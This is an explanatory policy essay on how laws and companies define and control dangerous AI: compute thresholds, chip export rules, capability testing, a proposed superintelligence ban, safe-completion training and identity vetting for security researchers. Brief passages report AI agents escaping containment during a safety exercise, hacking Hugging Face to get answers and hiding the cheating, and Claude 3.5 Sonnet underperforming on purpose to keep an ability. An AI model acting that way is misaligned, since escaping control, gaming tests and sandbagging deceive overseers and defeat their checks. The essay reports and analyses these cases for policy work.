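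Users can also run many copies of a model at once. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether hundreds of small models working together would be less dangerous than a single large one. The question became less hypothetical in 2026 when, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The training compute of the underlying model would be the same whether OpenAI had run one agent or a thousand.

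A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, so a dangerous model could fall well below California's threshold. Chips also keep getting cheaper, so more companies will train models above the threshold, including harmless ones. Regulators can't fix both problems by moving the threshold, because excluding the harmless models requires raising it and including the efficient dangerous ones requires lowering it.

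According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight*, New York's RAISE Act at first defined frontier models by either very large-scale training or *knowledge distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. Developers often create small models this way, so the original definition could cover some that a training-compute threshold alone would miss. The amended definition in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) refers only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

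A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models regulators should look at first, because most models that introduce new abilities are expensive to train and the developer knows in advance that the rule will apply. The threshold is much less suitable for deciding which models are safe enough to leave alone.

### Chips built to fit the export limits

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to fit an American export limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to sell China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance score of at least 4,800. Officials calculate this score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with.

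Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of only 400 GB/s. It later adapted its faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. Like the rifle makers who removed the bayonet mount, Nvidia gave up the listed feature its customers would miss least. The slower connections caused some inconvenience, because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, but DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work around them.

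| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about connection speed, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. It also added a measure called *performance density*, which is processing performance divided by chip area. Without it, a maker could have sold several small chips in place of one powerful one. For a chip with the performance density of Nvidia's next product, the new limit on processing performance was 2,400.

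That product was the H20, which scored 2,368. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made it much worse for training, so the new rule had clearly achieved more than the old one. But its memory was faster than the H100's. How fast a model answers depends largely on how quickly the chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 was good at running the new reasoning models. Officials had restricted the property that matters most for training just before inference became much more important. Compute thresholds for models have the same weakness.

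The department told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence as well, this time because of its memory and connection speeds. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

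The department's rule of January 2026 put the new policy into effect. Officials would review licence applications case by case if the chips had a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 was within those limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were not, and officials would still normally refuse licences for them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a company could send China at most half as many as it sold to American customers. Exporters also had to check who their customers were and show that the chips weren't for military use, so the rule combined a capability restriction with vetted access.

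Chips are about as easy to measure as any technology, since makers publish chip speeds and laboratories can confirm them. Yet in a little over three years, American officials supplemented the basic measure of processing performance with connection speed, performance density and memory speed, and they changed their minds about which ones mattered.

### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could test models directly for the abilities that worry them instead of relying on proxies. To test whether a model could help with biological weapons, developers usually begin with written questions about practical laboratory problems, because textbook knowledge is easy to find elsewhere. They compare the model's score with human experts' scores. They may also give the model a longer task, such as designing a DNA sequence that would get past a supplier's screening.

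A more realistic and more expensive method is an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. In 2025 Anthropic asked participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. A good written plan is still far from a working weapon, and Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

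A test can show that a model has an ability much more convincingly than it can show that the model lacks it. If a model breaks into a well-protected test network, evaluators know that it can do so. If it fails, it may still have the ability, because the evaluators may have written poor instructions, given it too little time or left out a tool it needed.

A test may also miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 1% of attempts. If evaluators try 100 times, the chance that they never see it succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A criminal who tries 1,000 times can expect about ten successes. This is a serious problem for hacking, where the criminal can easily see which attempt worked. It matters less for biology, since someone who gets 1,000 recipes from a model, ten of them correct, still has to find out which ten.

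Some models may fail on purpose. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a maths test along with documents implying that a high score would lead its developers to remove its ability to do maths. The model scored lower than it did without those documents. Evaluators can check for this by training the model further on the test task, which often reveals what it can really do.

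High scores can also be misleading, because a model may have seen the questions during training or found a shortcut, such as always choosing the longest answer. A regulator should therefore trust success at a realistic task more than success on a multiple-choice test.

Even an accurate test describes only the system tested. Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose 2023 paper Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, found that most of the ways they examined to improve a finished model, such as better instructions, access to tools and fine-tuning, helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In January 2025 researchers at Berkeley fine-tuned an open-weight model for less than $450, and it then did about as well as o1's preview version on several maths and programming tests.

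A developer can anticipate some of this by attacking its own model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The result still fell short of the company's threshold for "high" capability. This kind of test provides much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, but it doesn't cover tools and methods that people invent later. A developer can repeat the tests and, if the results change, withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but not to one whose weights it has released.

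Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability would discourage the testing on which everyone else relies. A company that finds such an ability takes on new legal duties, which it could avoid by not looking. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring all large developers to run the tests and publish the results, but they would then need some other way to decide which developers count as large.

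They also note that dangerous tendencies may emerge during training, when nobody knows exactly what the unfinished model can do. If the law banned developing a model with a certain ability, a developer would then find out that its model had that ability only by breaking the law.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Some laws already define danger by its outcome. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers use this definition to decide what to assess and plan for, but the compute threshold determines which developers have to do it. A vague definition does less harm here because a company can find out whether the law applies without knowing how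 many people its model could kill.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would give outcomes a bigger role in defining dangerous AI capabilities. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. One definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

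The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with almost four times that many operations. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison, the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

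Whether the definition covers a model depends on which humans the model is compared with and who chooses the tasks. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 90 of 100 tasks but the best expert at only 20. The definition covers the model if "human" means an average adult, but not if it means the best expert. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, set a lower bar. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could "easily" modify to do so. California's rule on convertible pistols specifies the part that has to be replaced and limits the tools to common household ones, but with AI, it isn't obvious whether $450 of fine-tuning is easy.

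The definition based on destroying humanity comes closer to the real fear, but nobody can test for it directly. Evaluators could check whether a system can hack a simulated power grid or persuade people to obey it, and then argue about whether those abilities threaten humanity. A company's lawyers would reply that its system had never disempowered anybody. Since a violation could lead to prison, prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and the only conclusive proof would be the catastrophe itself. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

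A supporter could fairly answer that a campaign needs a simple goal and that the details can come later. People campaigned simply for an "assault weapons ban", and the statute still listed models, features and magazine sizes. But somebody has to write that list before a court can enforce a ban, and if campaigners can't tell legislators what it should contain, the companies' lawyers will propose their own version.

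The bill does have such a list. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

An AI system's abilities to deceive its supervisors and rewrite itself are much more closely related to the danger than most of the features on the 1994 rifle list, because a system with both would be hard to control. A developer who removed these abilities would make the system safer, which wasn't true of a rifle maker who removed the bayonet mount.

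The rifle features were much easier to recognise than AI capabilities, though. Anyone can see a bayonet mount, but a chatbot that can write a convincing villain or play poker arguably has the capacity to deceive humans. Existing systems may also fail a test based on what they actually do, since Axios reports that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating. A programming assistant that edits its own settings could count as modifying its functions. Help with weapons is a matter of degree, so the law would need to specify how much is too much and whether to compare the model with a library, a search engine or other AI models.

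What happens to a system with one of these characteristics also matters. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, while Stan describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign to watch for. If one characteristic is enough for a ban, as one feature was under California's rifle law of 2000, the bill could prohibit many of today's general-purpose models.

If the characteristics served as warning signs, they would work more like the schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors use those schedules to decide where to look, while a broad definition determines what is illegal. A company that found a way around the list would still be subject to the ban. This design seems better because an imprecise list would not make ordinary chatbots illegal. But chemical inspectors can check whether the quantity of a chemical fits its stated purpose, and inspectors of an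 AI model would have no similar quantity to check.

People who distrust feature lists sometimes prefer the example of nuclear weapons. Every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make in secret, so governments limited the spread of bombs by controlling these materials rather than by agreeing on a perfect definition of a bomb. They backed the controls with sanctions and occasionally military force. Governments could control very large clusters of chips in the same way if superintelligence turns out to require them. If somebody can reach it with a better algorithm and a modest number of chips, no input will be scarce enough to control, and DeepSeek's R1 model is slight evidence that this could happen.

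### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers can avoid many of these problems by defining which companies to regulate rather than which models. In their example, a "covered frontier developer" is any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say lawmakers could choose a different amount, or count only spending on computing.

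Accountants have long experience measuring what a company spends. The leading AI companies change much more slowly than their models do, so legislators wouldn't have to update the rule as often. It would have applied to OpenAI equally before and after the release of o1-mini. It wouldn't apply to startups unless they had raised an enormous amount of money. American law regulates banks and insurers in a similar way, because careless management can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

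The strongest argument for regulating the company is that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security. A company could use a model internally without releasing it. Removing dangerous knowledge from a powerful model's training data won't help much if the company connects that model to a weaker one that still has the knowledge. A rule for the company can deal with all of these, for example by requiring security checks on staff or a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

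It also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their products, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define how big a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found, and also before a decision likely to increase their systems' abilities substantially.

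*AI Is Not A Product*, by Leicht, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Leicht points out that the knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor can also make it useful to a criminal. A regulator who looks only at scams, or only at biological weapons, will see the harm there and ignore the benefits elsewhere. He would rather regulate developers and control who has access to compute, data and models. He accepts that some scams and other crimes will become easier as a result, though people who lose their savings to those scams may object to that tradeoff.

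State lawmakers have adopted part of the idea. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's original law classed developers as large if they had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state replaced this spending test with California's revenue test in 2026. The same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amended New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

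These laws are hybrids, and they still have some of the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. A company that trained only efficient models below 10^26 operations would not be covered, whatever its revenue. California's law requires a covered company to publish a safety report only when it releases a new or substantially modified *frontier* model, so the company could release a model like o1-mini without one.

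Revenue is also a worse measure than spending for this purpose. A startup that had raised $3 billion and spent half of it in a year on training a powerful model would meet the $1 billion spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, even if it had nothing to sell yet. Under the state laws, it would count as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would avoid the heaviest duties when it might be taking the biggest risks. Legislators may have preferred revenue because companies already report it for tax, whereas a spending test would require agreement on what counts as AI research.

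A company might try to stay below a financial limit by splitting its spending or revenue among subsidiaries. Lawmakers can prevent this fairly easily by counting affiliated companies together, as both states do with revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

It is much harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to people who spend very little. Under New York's law, Davis Wright Tremaine notes, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers. That makes sense for a dentist with an AI booking system, but it also means that a small firm could download a powerful open-weight model, remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars and sell access to it without being covered. The original developer may be in another country and have no business in New York.

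Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier. A second rule with a lower limit might work if only a few smaller companies had the dangerous models, but they doubt that this would last. Government restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little unless other countries did the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, probably with the help of the best frontier models. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, because any new danger would appear first in their systems.

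## Whether intent can be observed, and vetting users instead

A law that depends on intent works only if somebody can find out what a person meant to do. Courts cannot observe intent directly, but they have centuries of practice at inferring it. An AI company has to make a similar judgement about a stranger within seconds, usually from a few lines of text.

### What courts have to go on

Suppose a shop burns down at night. The owner had doubled his insurance a week earlier and taken his family photographs home that afternoon. He told the police he was out of town, but a camera shows he wasn't. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but a jury may reasonably decide that all three are unlikely to be coincidences.

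Quantities and sales methods can also show intent. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a mail-order company's conviction for conspiring with a doctor who sold morphine illegally. The doctor had ordered enough for about 400 doses a day, far more than a small-town practice could need. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on a later gun case, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), notes that Direct Sales had encouraged these purchases with discounts and advertisements. A company might fill such a large order out of carelessness, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for repeatedly encouraging more.

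Investigators can gather this kind of evidence because the defendant has already acted. They have months to search his house, read his letters and question his friends, and a judge can order reluctant witnesses to testify.

### One question from two people

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might be a programmer who wants to fix the flaws before releasing her software, or a criminal who wants to break into somebody else's. The company usually can't tell whether the code really belongs to the user, and anyone can download the code of many widely used programs.

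The company may know nothing about this user except an email address and a few messages. It can ask how the user plans to use the answer, but it can't check whether the user is telling the truth. A long record of requests is more informative, as Anderljung and Hazell argued, but a new user doesn't have one.

Even a good filter can flag mostly honest users when attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people ask security questions and 100 of them are attackers. If a filter flags 90% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else, it flags 90 attackers and 4,995 honest users, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are attackers.

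If both groups word their questions identically, a filter that reads only the question can't do even that well. The chance that the user is an attacker stays at one in 1,000 after the company reads the question.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI used to train its models to comply with or refuse a request depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the weakness of this method. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question but refused a blunter version that asked for exactly the same information, so the refusal depended on the question's tone rather than the danger of the answer.

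Their alternative, *safe-completion*, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. For example, a question about car thieves' most effective strategies now gets a broad overview of well-known methods.

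To create training examples, the researchers give an existing model the safety rules with each request and tell it to choose one of three responses: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details, or a polite refusal that suggests alternatives. A second model discards the unsafe results. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining examples without showing it the rules, so that it learns to apply them from memory.

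The second stage is reinforcement learning. Other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The table shows how this might work for a dual-use question, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
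| Overview without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously dangerous answer scores zero, however helpful it is. If the researchers had added the scores instead, the complete instructions would have scored 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal. An answer can also score well for helpfulness by explaining a refusal clearly or offering a safe alternative, so the scoring favors such answers over a bare refusal.

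Intent still matters in one situation, when the user states it. If a user announces that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

### How well safe-completion worked

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first major model OpenAI trained with safe-completion, although those two models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and each model answered every prompt four times.

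According to the automated graders, safe-completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer in the controlled experiment and made little difference to the safety of answers to benign and malicious prompts. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The researchers then asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts on topics related to illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. The percentages for helpfulness don't add up to 100 because reviewers could declare a tie.

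| Model | Answers rated safe or borderline safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion) | 90% | 56% |

When the newer models did give unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged that 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Severity matters for a method that doesn't try to identify attackers, because some of them will always get an answer. But GPT-5 was also a more capable model, and in the controlled experiment, safe-completion made the safe answers to biology prompts more helpful without making answers safe more often.

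Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain reflects how the researchers defined helpfulness. They gave a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model that learns to add advice scores higher without giving malicious users anything they asked for.

In the controlled experiment, safety also fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the harms involved were mostly minor. All the prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about determined attackers. The researchers also still needed a model to sort the prompts by intent from the text alone, and they admit that it sometimes labelled a dual-use prompt malicious.

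Safe-completion treats the programmer and the criminal alike, which is fair but frustrating for a professional who needs the missing details. A vaccine researcher may already know everything in a safe overview. *ALTSTEER* (2026), one of the later attempts at better partial answers, keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Neither method can identify which users should get the full answer.

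### Mexico's case against the gun makers

A manufacturer's intent is also difficult to prove. Mexico has only one gun store, and most of the guns found at its crime scenes come from the United States. In 2021 its government sued Smith & Wesson and several other gun companies, arguing that they deliberately profited from sales to drug cartels.

American law protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The protection does not apply if a company knowingly broke a law on gun sales, or helped somebody else break one, and this caused the harm. Mexico therefore had to show that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales. An appeals court let the case continue in 2024 because it thought the allegations closely resembled the facts of the morphine case.

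The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion dealt with three groups of allegations:

- **Sales to bad dealers.** Mexico said the companies knew which dealers supplied traffickers and kept selling to them. Kagan replied that manufacturers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, so the complaint gave little reason to think the manufacturers knew who the bad dealers were. The morphine company had dealt directly with one particular doctor.
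- **Failure to stop trafficking.** The companies could have imposed stricter conditions on dealers. The court treated this as inaction, which usually isn't enough. It had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it held that Twitter and other social networks had not aided terrorists by failing to remove their accounts.
- **Design and marketing.** Mexico pointed to "military style" guns, models with Spanish names and serial numbers that criminals could scratch off. Law-abiding customers might like the same guns and names, and federal law didn't require better serial numbers.

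The court assumed that Mexico's specific factual claims were true and decided that they didn't amount to aiding and abetting. It did not find that the companies had innocent intentions. The case ended before Mexico could demand the companies' internal emails, which are often the best evidence of what a company intended.

The *Harvard Law Review* comment objects that the line between action and inaction depends on how you describe what happened. A driver who hits a pedestrian can be said to have "failed to brake", which sounds like inaction, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Likewise, a company with a long sales record can describe continued sales to a suspicious dealer as routine business.

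This criticism is persuasive, but it doesn't address Kagan's point that Mexico's accusations were too general. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote that Mexico had faulted the whole industry without showing which companies had broken which laws. A future plaintiff who could name a dealer and produce a written warning and records of later shipments would have a much better case.

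### Suppliers of digital services

The court applied similar reasoning to the internet provider Cox in March 2026 and required proof that a supplier intended people to use its service for infringement. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the law should keep other grounds for liability. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had argued for a similar position, so it isn't neutral.

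Marketing is one of the few things that can still prove such an intention. In 2005 the court ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company that promoted its software to people looking for free music. Mondaq notes that Sony had no comparable evidence that Cox promoted infringement. An AI company would be in a similar position to Grokster if it advertised a "hacking assistant for other people's accounts", but probably not if it sold the same abilities as a programming assistant.

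The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks the Cox decision could matter for generative AI services. Cox was a copyright case and the gun case involved a special statute, so neither settles what an AI developer owes the victims of a cyberattack. But if courts take the same approach, a developer that sells access through cloud companies could say, like the gun makers, that it didn't know who the final customers were. Rules that depend on a supplier's knowledge also give suppliers a reason not to check their customers. A legal duty to check them would remove the excuse of not knowing.

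### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet security researchers

A company can check who a user is instead of guessing why they want an answer. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but anyone with a paid account can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and requires approval.

When Fable's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model often answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In most Claude applications, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. When Anthropic introduced the first version of Fable in June, it acknowledged that the safeguards produced false positives and said it was trying to reduce them.

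Security professionals who need more can apply for one of three levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The levels cover Mythos and recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Testing power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
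| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must provide evidence that outsiders can check, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a recent software flaw. A small firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two certified testers and supplies a document from recent work.

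Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for turning an organisation down at any level, including its legal environment, the risk that somebody could divert the model or force the organisation to share access, and whether it mainly serves armies, intelligence agencies or police forces.

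Even for approved users, all three levels prohibit extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, among other things, as well as any request with a stated malicious purpose. Customers normally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for abuse.

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It combines identity checks with automated monitoring, and security teams can apply to an invitation-only scheme for more capable or less restricted models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for people defending software and infrastructure. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

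That month OpenAI offered approved defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.4 model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that the model could analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI warned that it might restrict access for customers whose use it couldn't see.

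Vetting checks an applicant's job and identity, which are only proxies for intent, so a corrupt employee at a respected firm would probably pass. But he would know that the AI company had his name and a record of his requests, which makes punishment a more serious threat. Requiring a passport and a selfie would presumably also discourage most criminals from applying.

In the earlier example, suppose vetting admits 10,000 of the honest users and only one of the 100 attackers. The company could answer every question these people asked and help just one attacker, whose name it would know. The other 89,900 honest users, who either didn't apply or didn't qualify, would still have to put up with the filter.

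### The evidence from gun permits

Vetted access to AI is too new to have a long record, but American states have vetted gun buyers for decades. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check at the time of sale. Under a *permit-to-purchase* law, the buyer must first get a permit, usually from the police or another public authority. Applicants often have to appear in person and give fingerprints, and some states require safety training.

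RAND said in January 2026 that its final review gave "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce both gun homicides and homicides overall. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that RAND rated this evidence "limited", the same rating it gave the evidence on magazine bans and mass shootings. Ordinary murders kill far more people than mass shootings do, and RAND found no clear effect on them from either feature ban.

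Much of the evidence comes from two states. Connecticut began requiring permits for handguns in 1995. Kara Rudolph and colleagues (2015) compared the state with a "synthetic Connecticut", a weighted average of other states whose earlier murder rates had followed a similar path. Over the next ten years, Connecticut's gun homicide rate was about 40% lower than the synthetic state's. Murders without guns showed no similar fall, which suggests that the permits caused the drop, rather than a general decline in violence.

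Missouri did the reverse and repealed its permit law in 2007. Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) estimated that gun homicides afterwards were 47% higher than they would have been without the repeal. They also followed Connecticut until 2017 and found a smaller reduction in gun homicides there, about 28%.

Murders fell after Connecticut introduced permits and rose after Missouri abolished them, which is encouraging. But each estimate depends on a single state and on how closely a combination of other states matches it. Connecticut raised the minimum age for buying a handgun at the same time, and Missouri's repeal law also made it easier to claim self-defence. Changing the years studied also lowered the Connecticut estimate from 40% to 28%.

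A larger study by Michael Siegel, a public health professor at Tufts University, covered 1976 to 2022. According to TheGunMag, which the Second Amendment Foundation publishes, 12 states adopted universal background checks without permits in that period and seven adopted permit laws. Gun homicides changed little in the first group and fell by between 2% and 32% in the second. That range probably describes the uncertainty around one average estimate, not the separate results of seven states. If so, the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

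Siegel concluded that campaigners should concentrate on permits instead of background checks, Medical Xpress (2024) reports. Most earlier studies had grouped together background check laws with and without permits, so some of the effect credited to checks may have come from permits. But RAND found moderate evidence that checks by licensed dealers reduce gun homicides, according to We Are The Mighty. Seven states are too few to settle the disagreement, particularly since states that adopt permits tend to have other strict gun laws.

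Reviewers also grade the same kind of evidence very differently. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls the evidence that licensing reduces gun homicides and suicides "strong". RAND is unusually cautious and, according to The Trace (2024), rates few combinations of policy and outcome above "inconclusive". A reasonable reading is that permits probably save lives, though the number is unknown.

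Gun permits could work in several ways, and not all of them apply to AI. Having to visit the police may discourage someone from buying guns for a criminal friend, and strict identity checks might similarly discourage people from buying AI access for someone else. The wait for a permit may also stop someone who is furious today but would have calmed down by next week, though it matters less for a criminal group that spends months planning an attack on a bank. Police usually check gun buyers for past crimes, whereas Anthropic asks security testers mainly for evidence of professional work, which is harder for an honest amateur to show than a clean record.

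### What vetting costs honest users

To join a vetting scheme, users have to hand over sensitive information. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* describes identity checks that Anthropic planned, separately from any such scheme, for accounts showing signs of fraud. Persona, an outside company, would store the documents, and Anthropic had not said when they might be deleted. American authorities could lawfully request them. The same worries apply to a security researcher's passport, and perhaps more so to the logs of her work, which may describe unfixed flaws. Some approved customers can avoid having their data kept, but only if they already have an exemption.

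Independent researchers can lose access as well as privacy. Many of them find serious flaws in their spare time, and companies pay rewards called bug bounties for reporting them. They can get Defense Access, which lets them confirm that a flaw is real, but Anthropic lets only organisations develop attack tools, however good an individual's record is. Someone who works alone may also have trouble getting access through other companies' products. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, staff told a user that the scheme was open to enterprise teams there but not to people on individual plans.

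Anthropic's scheme reaches many more people than its predecessor, Project Glasswing. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Glasswing had grown to only about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by June 2026. But organisations in countries whose governments could demand access may find it hard to join, even though attackers also target hospitals and banks there.

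TheGunMag reports a related objection that gun permits turn a constitutional right into a privilege the government can withhold. Access to Mythos is not a constitutional right, but someone denied a gun permit can usually appeal to a court, while Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. As more security work comes to depend on a few companies' models, an independent appeal would be useful.

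### Borrowed accounts and open-weight models

A checked identity helps only if the person who passed the check is the one using the model. Anthropic deals with this partly by limiting *API keys*, the codes that let a program use a model. Organisations must replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys and will require phishing-resistant login. The two higher levels also require staff to have background checks and to use devices that the organisation controls.

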